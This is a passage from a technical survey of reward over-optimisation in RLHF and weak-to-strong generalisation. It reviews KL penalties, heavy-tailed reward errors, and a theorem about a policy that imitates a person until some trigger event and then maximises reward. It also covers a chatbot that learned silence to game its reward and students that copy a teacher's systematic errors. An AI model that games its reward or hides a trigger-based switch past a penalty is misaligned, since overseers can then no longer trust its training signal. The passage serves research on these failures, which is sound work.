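In the standard experiment on this problem, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's comparisons of pairs of responses. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and used the gold model to measure whether the responses had improved.

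They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

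best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gain is largest at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the student could move further before the gold score fell. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were barely better than chance.

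In one test, a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters scored the responses of two students, one with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion. The larger student gained less because it started from a higher score, but it did not exploit the proxy more. Both students' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that these models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the pattern may not hold for more capable ones.

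The KL penalty gave no measurable protection beyond what stopping early provides. Across penalty strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the student had moved from its starting point. For a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Otherwise, it only made the student settle sooner. The result may depend on the training settings, and the reinforcement learning algorithm already limited how much the student could change at each step.

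*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train the student directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

If the penalty works like early stopping, a developer still has to know how far to let the student go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this distance to the amount of preference data. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the best possible gain grows roughly as

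√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Moving further than about log M brings no more real improvement. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the useful distance but raises the gain by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, which scored responses from a 4-billion-parameter model. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score closely followed the square root of log M, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The trend held when noise changed a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a student, so the experiment does not cover problems that arise during training.

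### Rare but enormous errors

A KL limit can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. The reward is heavy-tailed under the reference if the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In that case, some students have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is not itself heavy-tailed, these students' responses are on average hardly better than the reference's.

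Such a student behaves almost exactly like the reference but gives an extremely overrated response slightly more often. Suppose a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference. Raising the probability of rewards above 100 from one in a million to 1% adds about 1.5 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference. Raising the probability of rewards above 10,000 from one in a trillion to 0.01% adds the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.002 nats. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, raising these probabilities to the same 1% or 0.01% would produce a divergence of about 1 nat in either case, so looking for more extreme errors would not reduce the divergence.

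The theorem shows that these students exist but not that training would produce them. A cap on the reward rules them out, though it can also hide real differences between very good responses.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty can improve the student. If the true value and the error are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the student's average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

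The team measured the tails of two open reward models. On responses from a Llama chat model, the rewards of Starling 7B looked approximately normal. The team also searched for inputs that Starling overrates. A model that used the best one 1% of the time would have diverged from the reference model by more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it can't rule out larger errors.

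If reward models have light tails, the favourable theorem seems to conflict with the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the over-optimisation occurs because the independence assumption fails. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, and only mediocre responses have nonzero errors. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average quality back to where it started.

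### A reference that imitates people

The reference is usually a model trained to predict human text, but staying near it does not guarantee that a student will behave much as people do, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the reference, having seen limited data, gives it a probability of 1%. A student identical to the reference has a KL divergence of zero from it but an infinite KL divergence from the person.

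The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable rule by which the person might be acting. It gives more weight to rules with short programs and drops those that the data contradict. One such rule is "act like this person until some event happens, then maximise the reward". If the event has never happened, the data cannot contradict this rule. Suppose the switch takes 20 more bits to describe than the human behaviour alone. The combined rule then keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the rule for human behaviour alone, and a student can follow it with a total divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it acts.

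More training data helps very little. To get around the penalty, the student only needs an event that is simple to describe and has not happened yet, and simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No real model is an ideal imitator of this kind, so the team also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The trained model played a schoolteacher, and the original Mixtral played the pupil. The reward was higher when the pupil's replies sounded more positive. The team set a strict limit on the KL divergence over a whole 256-token conversation instead of using a penalty.

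With a limit of 20 nats on divergence from Mixtral, the schoolteacher learned to say nothing. The pupil then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start of the conversation, because once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral also predicted more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the trained model stayed silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained Mixtral's conversations better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat model and in 85% with the 10-nat model.

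A student's behaviour can therefore change completely even when its average divergence per token is small, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to look at the total divergence. A total divergence of ten nats is enough for a student to always do something that its reference does in only one of every 22,000 conversations.

They propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible rule for the person's behaviour assigns to it. If the person's true rule is among these, keeping a system within a given divergence from the cautious imitator also keeps it within that divergence from the person. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so they could not test it. They also expect any reference that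 rules out radically inhuman behaviour to limit how far a system can exceed human performance.

### Penalising where the student ends up

A student whose actions stay close to the reference's at every step can still reach very different states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, illustrate this with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the student gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise the student for differing from the reference in how often it reaches each state and takes each action there.

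They also replace KL with the χ² divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability to the reference's, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. In the three-response example at β = 1, the student is 916 times as likely as the reference to produce the exploit, which counts as 6.8 in KL's average and 916 in χ²'s. In the heavy-tailed example above, moving to the more extreme errors lowers the KL divergence from 0.08 to 0.002 but raises the χ² divergence from about 100 to about 10,000.

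Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the situations the reference encounters, and that the student never does anything the reference could not do. With both rewards measured in their standard deviations under the reference, they proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

When r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the lower bound on the change in true reward is −0.25, so the student may have become worse than the reference.

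The team compared the penalties in several environments. The table gives the median true reward with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
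| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Penalising actions alone barely improved on the reference in the pandemic task and did not improve on it in glucose control. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising states and penalising actions are equivalent, so only the choice between KL and χ² matters. The distinction between states and actions matters when a model acts over many steps, as tool-using agents do.

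The table shows what each penalty can achieve when someone uses the true reward to choose its strength. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory suggests a strength proportional to √(1 − r²), which a developer could estimate from trusted judgements of the reference's ordinary behaviour. Rare errors make this estimate unreliable. In the three-response example, the correlation r is about 0.83 if the exploit is really worth 0, but a sample of 100 responses from the reference would miss the exploit nine times out of ten. In those cases the estimated r would be 1, and the formula would give a penalty strength of zero.

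### Weak rewards for stronger students

Some recent experiments vary the penalty while a weaker model supplies the reward. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning. The reward for each token was the logarithm of the ratio of this weak model's probability for the token after that training to its probability before, so a stronger student received a higher reward for tokens that the training had made more likely. A KL penalty kept the student near its own starting point.

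One student, a model with 7 billion parameters, initially scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The weak model scored 51.3% after its training. Imitating the weak model lowered the student's score to about 50%, while using the change in the weak model as a reward raised it to 63.1%.

The best penalty strength differed between pairs of models. Too strong a penalty kept the student from following the reward, while too weak a penalty meant it could drift into text to which the weak model assigned low probability both before and after training, where the ratio of the two probabilities is mostly noise. A higher reward sometimes went with lower accuracy, so the right strength could not be chosen by reward alone. The weak model was also trained on problems with checkable answers, which makes its reward more reliable than one based on a supervisor's mistaken judgements.

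Other experiments also found no single strength that both prevents exploitation and leaves the student free to learn:

- **A small student.** *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports tests on Pythia 1B, which learned to summarise text. A stronger penalty kept it closer to the reference but also limited its exploration. A method that held back only those updates for which the reward model was unreliable reached a higher gold score.
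- **Three sizes of proxy.** In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), KL penalties of several strengths helped mainly near the starting model. Most of the standard methods still over-optimised.
- **Very strong penalties.** The tests in *ARMOR* (2026) began where over-optimisation sets in and used the best model so far as the reference. At β = 0.1, a hundred times the value used for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, training improved briefly and then became unstable. At β = 1, the penalty suppressed all changes alike.

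### What the reference can't distinguish

The penalty depends only on how likely the reference was to give a response, so it gives little protection against errors that the reference already makes. Suppose the reference gives a good answer 60% of the time and a flattering but wrong one 40% of the time, and the flawed reward is 1 for the good answer and 2 for the flattering one. With a penalty strength of β = 5, the student gives the flattering answer 45% of the time, and even an infinitely strong penalty would only reduce that to 40%. A reward model trained on human judgements and a reference trained on human writing may well share such errors.

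The penalty also holds back excellent responses that the reference rarely gives. Suppose the reward of 10 in the first example were correct, and the response that the reference gives once in 1,000 times were a brilliant solution. A penalty of 5 would still keep its probability below 1%. This matters more the further the student's potential exceeds what its reference normally does.

Some developers have dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer, since the reward is then less likely to be wrong. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that succeeded without the penalty. It also argues more broadly that a KL limit only confines the search for high scores to a smaller region, where the student still maximises the wrong reward.

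An alternative is to correct the reward where it is least reliable. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model that gives low scores to unfamiliar responses. Students trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, but those trained with the pessimistic model did better without one, because the penalty excluded good students far from the reference.

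Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead steer the student away from narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change in the response changes the score sharply. They argue that such peaks are often errors. Their method did better than a KL penalty whether the reward came from a reward model, rules or a language model acting as a judge. It may still lead the student to a wrong response if the reward model also overrates all similar responses.

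Ackermann and colleagues also tested resetting the reference, which means periodically replacing it with the current student and continuing with the same penalty. This lets the student move further, and it worked better than keeping the original reference. They attribute the benefit to the flatter regions that training reaches along the way, where the reward model is more accurate. But if each round runs to its optimum with the same reward, the effects multiply, so five rounds at β = 5 give the same result as one round at β = 1. In the three-response example, the exploit would start at 0.1%, remain below 1% after one round, and reach 92% after five.

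## How much of the student's success comes from pretraining?

Regularising a student toward its pretrained model helps only if the student learned something useful for the task in pretraining. Burns and colleagues expect that it usually did. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code follows the user's instructions. In this elicitation view of weak-to-strong generalisation, the teacher doesn't have to teach the skill, and its labels only have to indicate which of the student's concepts the task calls for.

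If the student already learned the relevant concept in pretraining, that would explain why poor labels can be enough. Suppose a student has 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no concepts, one of which is the right one, and the teacher is right 70% of the time. The right concept matches about 70% of the weak labels, and each of the others matches about 50%. After about 200 labels, the concept with the most matches is the right one with 99% probability, provided that none of the others fits the teacher's mistakes. Learning the same concept from scratch could take far more labels.

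### Measuring salience

The view depends on salience, meaning how easily one can draw a concept out of a model's internal representations. Burns and colleagues leave a good definition of salience as an open question, but they measure it roughly in two ways. They use the accuracy of a linear probe on the frozen model, and they use prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the task in the model's input, with or without a few solved examples.

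Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven language tasks. Prompting worked badly for most model sizes, but for the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples did about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks. When the five labels came from the weak teacher instead, prompting the largest students still matched or beat plain fine-tuning on the whole weakly labelled dataset, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better. Five labels, some of them wrong, can hardly teach a model a task, so these students must have learned most of what they needed in pretraining. Burns and colleagues suspect that prompting works especially well on tasks that resemble something in the pretraining data, as many of these probably did.

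### Related text without the answers

If salience matters, making a concept more salient should help the student. Earlier researchers had found that a language model trained to predict online reviews forms a clear internal representation of sentiment without being told which reviews are positive. Burns and colleagues tried the same kind of training, on text without labels, for reward modelling, where students had usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

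Each example in their data has a conversation, at least two candidate replies, and a person's judgement of which reply is better. Before any training on weak labels, the team trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and all the replies, including those ranked worst, but not the judgements. This step, called generative fine-tuning, raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

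The extra text also improved models trained on correct labels, so the team gave the ceiling model the same extra training. This makes the comparison stricter. For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the student 63%, raising the ceiling from 70% to 72% lowers the PGR from 30% to 25%. The PGR also rose when the teachers received the extra training. Stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels peaked raised the PGR further, to between 30% and 40%.

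Some of the gain may come from leakage, because people or stronger models wrote some of the replies. A student that learns to predict those replies learns what better replies look like, even if nobody marks them as better. Nobody could supply such text for a system that already writes better than any available person or model. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the test with replies from weaker models only.

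### A student that had never seen a class label

The AlexNet experiment avoids this problem. AlexNet labelled 40,000 ImageNet photographs for two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that needs no labels. The team trained a linear probe on each frozen student and tested the probes on another 10,000 photographs.

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
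| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Neither student could have named any class before this training, so the names must have come from AlexNet's labels. Their ability to tell the classes apart better than AlexNet must have come from pretraining. The stronger student, ViT-B/8, gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of its larger gap.

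### What could the student do before training?

Language models are different because they can often attempt a task without any training on it. PGR doesn't account for this. Suppose a teacher solves 20% of chess puzzles, the ceiling model 60%, and the student 45% after training on the teacher's labels. The student's PGR is 0.63, which looks like a success. But if its zero-shot baseline, meaning its score without fine-tuning or solved examples, was 50%, then training on the weak labels made it worse.

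Some students in the 2023 chess experiments fell below this baseline. Even correct labels can cause this if they cover only easy cases. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy puzzles with the right answers. The models improved on average, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did about as well as zero-shot or slightly worse.

A zero-shot baseline can be misleading. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 models four examples with random labels, which contain no information about the right answers. The examples raised accuracy over zero-shot by about 10 points at judging solutions to grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and by about 13 points at judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They probably helped by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

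On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels and reached about 68% with correct ones. A student that beats its zero-shot score by 10 points after training on weak labels may therefore have learned little more than the format. Accuracy with random labels is a better baseline than the zero-shot score, because only gains beyond it can come from what the teacher got right.

### Predicting the result from the two models' features

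The teacher's pretraining matters as well. The label-free metric in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* comes from a theorem about how far a student falls short of its strong ceiling. Let y be the list of correct answers. Let P_w be the operation that turns any list of answers into the closest fit that the teacher's main features allow, given its regularisation, and P_s the same for the student. Then, up to a small error,

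average squared difference between student and ceiling = ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

where n is the number of examples and I leaves a list unchanged. (I − P_w)y is what the teacher gets wrong. Applying P_s keeps only the part of that error that the student's features can express. The metric replaces y, which nobody knows, with whichever labels of a fixed size would make the result largest.

In the paper's simplest example, the correct answer has variance 1. The student's main feature is the answer itself, while 60% of the variance in the teacher's main feature comes from the answer and 40% from noise. The teacher's best prediction has an error of 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from shrinking the answer to 60% of its correct size and 0.24 from noise. The student has no main feature that corresponds to the noise and overfits it only benignly, as Wu and Sahai's student did, so its error on new inputs is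 0.16.

To test the metric, the researchers had 150 small transformers teach a model pretrained on molecules. The teachers came in three sizes and had made 1 to 50 passes through the pretraining data. Some of the smallest teachers produced better students than larger ones did, probably because they had trained longer. Size also predicted the student's error poorly among the smaller language models that taught Qwen-7B, while the metric still tracked it closely. But the researchers changed only the teacher within each set of experiments, so the results can't show which pretraining makes a good student.

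### Leaving the teacher out

If the student already has the concept, it may not need a teacher at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It looks for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another:

score = α × Σ log P(label of example i | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

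where α is a weight. A contradiction is a pair of labels that can't both hold, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both "true". Without this term, giving every example the same label could score well.

The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Otherwise, it usually rejects the change, and rejection becomes more likely as the search goes on.

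The next table gives the accuracy of Llama models that learned from different labels. The last two tasks are to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca) and to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | Labels from outside | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 (correct) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (correct) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (one person's judgement) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
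| Blog authors | 80.5 (correct) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

People scored only 60% on the blog task, so ICM drew out an ability beyond that of its human supervisors. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

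Later work has weakened these results somewhat. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the original prompts ended in a stray space, which may have lowered some scores. On the blog task, they measured a zero-shot score of about 75%, where Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. With many correctly labelled examples, the score was about 78%, which leaves a gap of roughly three points for any method to close. They also point out that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA can leak correct labels, because it depends on knowing which answers to a question are true or false together.

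On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels from the published ICM code rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. Someone without correct labels would not have known when to stop. Simpler methods scored almost as well as training on correct labels on some datasets. One was to have the model label the data, remove contradictions and train on the result. But these comparisons used small sets of correct labels. With more than ten times as many on GSM8K and Alpaca, training on correct labels gained about another 10 points, while the unsupervised methods gained little or nothing, and some collapsed. In these experiments, pretraining could replace a few thousand correct labels but not tens of thousands.

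*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM and similar methods as regularisation toward the pretrained model. The less likely a labelling is under that model, the larger its penalty. The paper proves that self-improvement succeeds when the model's prior closely approximates the process that generates the data. Because these methods use no outside labels, all the information about the correct labels has to come from the reference, which is the pretrained model.

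Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pairs of poems. They counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one, but the prompt asked only for the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. The model could surely detect the word "sun", but it had no reason to connect the word with quality. A few dozen weak labels might have provided that connection.

### When the most salient concept is the wrong one

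An unsupervised method can also find a coherent concept that nobody asked for. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, an Anthropic-supported study, built datasets in which this was likely. They did not run ICM itself but used a cheaper relative, bootstrapped prompting, in which the model's answers from one round become the examples for the next. They also tested several probes:

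- **Contrast-consistent search (CCS)** looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives opposite and confident scores to "this claim is true" and "this claim is false".
- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** takes the direction along which such pairs differ most.
- **Easy-to-hard probes** learn from correct labels on an easy task, here comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that they will carry over to a hard one.

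The first test used pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points when the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient of the three features. They inferred its salience from the drop in accuracy, so salience mostly describes the pattern here and doesn't independently explain it.

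The methods had more trouble with concepts that occur naturally in the data. The LIAR dataset contains political statements labelled for factual correctness and political leaning. When prompted to identify left-wing statements, all methods gave answers that followed the leaning labels, as they should. When prompted to identify factually correct statements, all but the ensembles of PCA probes still gave answers that followed leaning more closely than fact. When prompted to identify sexually explicit online comments, most methods gave answers that matched toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

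Rare cases were another problem. The study used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which installed malware, and measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one (guessing would score 0.5). When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, as they might be in practice, none of the methods that learned from them exceeded 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't learn from those sequences, reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

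The last dataset mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would score the opinions near the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. This share is 50% if a method treats the mathematics and the opinions alike. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to a shorter account of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). Combining many probes, or mixing easy labelled data with unsupervised training, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

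The study did not test fine-tuning or students with a weak teacher. Weak labels contain at least some information about the intended concept, and we can roughly calculate when that would be enough. Suppose each labelling receives a penalty of −log P per statement, as in ICM. If the model predicts labels for political leaning with 95% probability and labels for truth with 80%, the penalty is 0.05 for leaning and 0.22 for truth.

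Fitting the teacher's labels adds to the loss. The labels agree with political leaning half the time, so this adds 0.69 for leaning. For truth, it adds 0.61 if the teacher is right 70% of the time and 0.50 if it is right 80% of the time. The total is then 0.74 for leaning, compared with 0.83 for truth with the 70% teacher and 0.72 with the 80% teacher. The student therefore learns the truth only from the 80% teacher, and even 80% might not be enough if the teacher's mistakes followed political leaning.

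### Which pretraining has been shown to help?

To show that a kind of pretraining contributes to the student's success, an experiment has to compare students that differ only in that pretraining. The generative fine-tuning test does this, and it provides evidence that training on text from the task itself helps, at least when some of that text comes from stronger writers. Yao, Wang and colleagues made the comparison for general pretraining on text, using partly trained Pythia and OLMo models, which began to beat their teachers only after enough pretraining. The DINO experiment shows that pretraining without labels can be sufficient, but it includes no student with less pretraining or a different kind.

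Burns and colleagues recommend generative fine-tuning for other tasks too, but they tested it only on preference data. Outside image recognition, it is still unclear whether weak labels can draw out abilities that a model acquired without human examples, for instance through reinforcement learning. The elicitation view, when applied to human values, assumes that pretraining produces the right concept and that no similar concept, such as what people would approve of, is more salient.

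## What if the teacher's mistakes are easy to learn?

A teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how good its student will be. Two teachers can each get 30% of the questions wrong, yet one's student may correct most of those mistakes while the other's copies nearly all of them. Much of the difference comes from how easily each student can learn the pattern in its teacher's mistakes.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

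Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions, using the activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family. The teacher and student were both linear classifiers on these activations. The teacher could use only the first k activations, while the student could use them all, so it could reproduce the teacher exactly. The teacher learned from 10,000 correct labels, then labelled another 13,000 questions.

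The students did little better than their teachers, and they agreed with their teachers much more often than the teachers were right. The team then randomly flipped correct labels until they were wrong as often as the teacher's. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels, because the mistakes had no pattern to learn. In a third version, the team added random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 activations. The student came close to that teacher's accuracy before the flips, so it had learned the teacher's systematic errors but not the random ones.

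The team also made several sets of labels for each of several language datasets, all with the same error rate as a real weak model. One set had errors on random examples, another on the longest prompts, and another on the examples where the strong ceiling model was least confident. The PGR varied widely between the sets. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training, whereas with a real weak model's errors they often peaked early. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned to copy them much faster, since they only had to learn to reverse their answers above a certain length.

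Randomly flipping some of a real teacher's labels doesn't hide the pattern in its mistakes for long. When Burns and colleagues tried this, students matched the teacher less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

### Writing the weak label into the prompt

In the most extreme version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues added text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every prompt, choosing "correct" or "incorrect" to match the weak label. The student could then fit its training labels perfectly by repeating that word.

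| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The students could still do the tasks, but their answers showed almost none of that ability. The confidence loss helped on several tasks but not on most. It probably didn't help on the rest because the student is already repeating the label by the time the loss begins to reinforce its answers.

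A human supervisor's judgement won't appear in the prompt like this. But if a model can predict that judgement almost as easily as it could copy it, a developer can't remove this ability by editing the prompt.

### Errors tied to a rare group

Many real errors fall between these extremes because the teacher relies on a feature that usually goes with the right answer. The standard example is telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. Animals on the usual background form the majority group, and the others form the minority. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed what happens when the minority's share differs between the teacher's training data and the student's.

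In their linear model, both teacher and student can represent the task, and the teacher's errors come from noise in its training labels. Let a be the minority's share of the teacher's data and b its share of the student's. Suppose the student has plenty of weak labels and represents backgrounds in a completely different way from the teacher. On a test with equal groups, the errors are then proportional to

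teacher: k + (½ − a)² m

student: 1 + (b − a)² m

where k is one more than the number of background features the teacher uses, and m measures how far apart the two groups are. The student avoids the noise in the teacher's background features, which lowers the first term from k to 1. But it also absorbs the average error that the teacher makes on the student's data, and this error grows as the student's mix of groups moves away from the mix on which the teacher trained.

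When k = 3, m = 40 and the teacher's data had 40% minority examples, the teacher's error is 3.4. If the student's data also has 40%, its error is 1. If it has only 10%, its error is 4.6, and adding more weak labels will not bring it below the teacher's. With these shares of 40% for the teacher and 10% for the student, the student's error is higher than the teacher's whenever m is above 12.5(k − 1).

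Balancing the student's data can therefore increase the student's error when the teacher's data was unbalanced. With a = 0.1 and the same k and m, the teacher's error is 9.4. The student's error is 1 if its data has the same imbalance and 7.4 if its data is balanced.

Experiments on four image datasets followed this pattern. The students were linear classifiers on frozen pretrained networks. When the teacher had trained on balanced groups, the student's gain increased with the share of minority examples in its data. When the teacher had trained on unbalanced groups, the gain was positive if the student's data had the same imbalance and shrank as that data became more balanced.

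The proposed remedy is to train the student as usual, keep the examples on which it is most confident, and train it again on those with the loss

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability the student gives to the weak label. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. A larger q weakens the pull of labels that the student considers unlikely. If it gives a label a probability of 1%, the pull on its log-odds is 0.99 with cross-entropy and 0.04 with q = 0.7. The method doesn't require anyone to know which group an example belongs to.

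Liu and colleagues tested the remedy with a balanced teacher and unbalanced student data, and with an unbalanced teacher and balanced student data. It improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, setting and model pair. The table shows the average relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training.

| Dataset | Misleading feature | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
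|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background of the bird | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ | link between age and gender in faces | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO | indoor or outdoor scene behind a cat or dog | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | background of the object | 11.7% | no clear worst group |

Choosing confident examples mattered more than the new loss. Retraining on all the examples lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while replacing the new loss with cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5.

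All three failures occurred when the teacher was trained on unbalanced data and the student on balanced data. There, the confidence filter tends to remove minority examples, which brings the student's data closer to the mix the teacher was trained on. So the filter works partly by dropping the cases where the teacher is least reliable. That won't help with mistakes the teacher makes on ordinary cases, or with mistakes the student has already learned to repeat confidently.

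### Choosing teachers by what the student inherits

If error structure matters this much, the most accurate teacher may not be the best one to learn from. In an example from Li and Cai, the teacher's average squared error is 5, made up of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the student can express only one of these directions. The student inherits the teacher's error in that direction and has a further error of 2 from the part of the truth it can't represent. Its total error is 3, lower than the teacher's, if it can express the direction with the smaller error, and 6 if it can express the other.

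The same problem arises when we combine teachers. Suppose teacher A has an error of 1, all of which the student can copy, and teacher B has an error of 9.01, of which the student can copy only 0.01. If the errors are unrelated, the most accurate mixture of their labels is 90% A and 10% B. A student trained on that mixture inherits an error of about 0.81, while one trained on B alone inherits 0.01. Li and Cai proved that the ratio of the first error to the second can be arbitrarily large.

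In their simulations, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when errors had more structure. They constructed these teachers for the simulations and do not establish how low the correlation is in practice.

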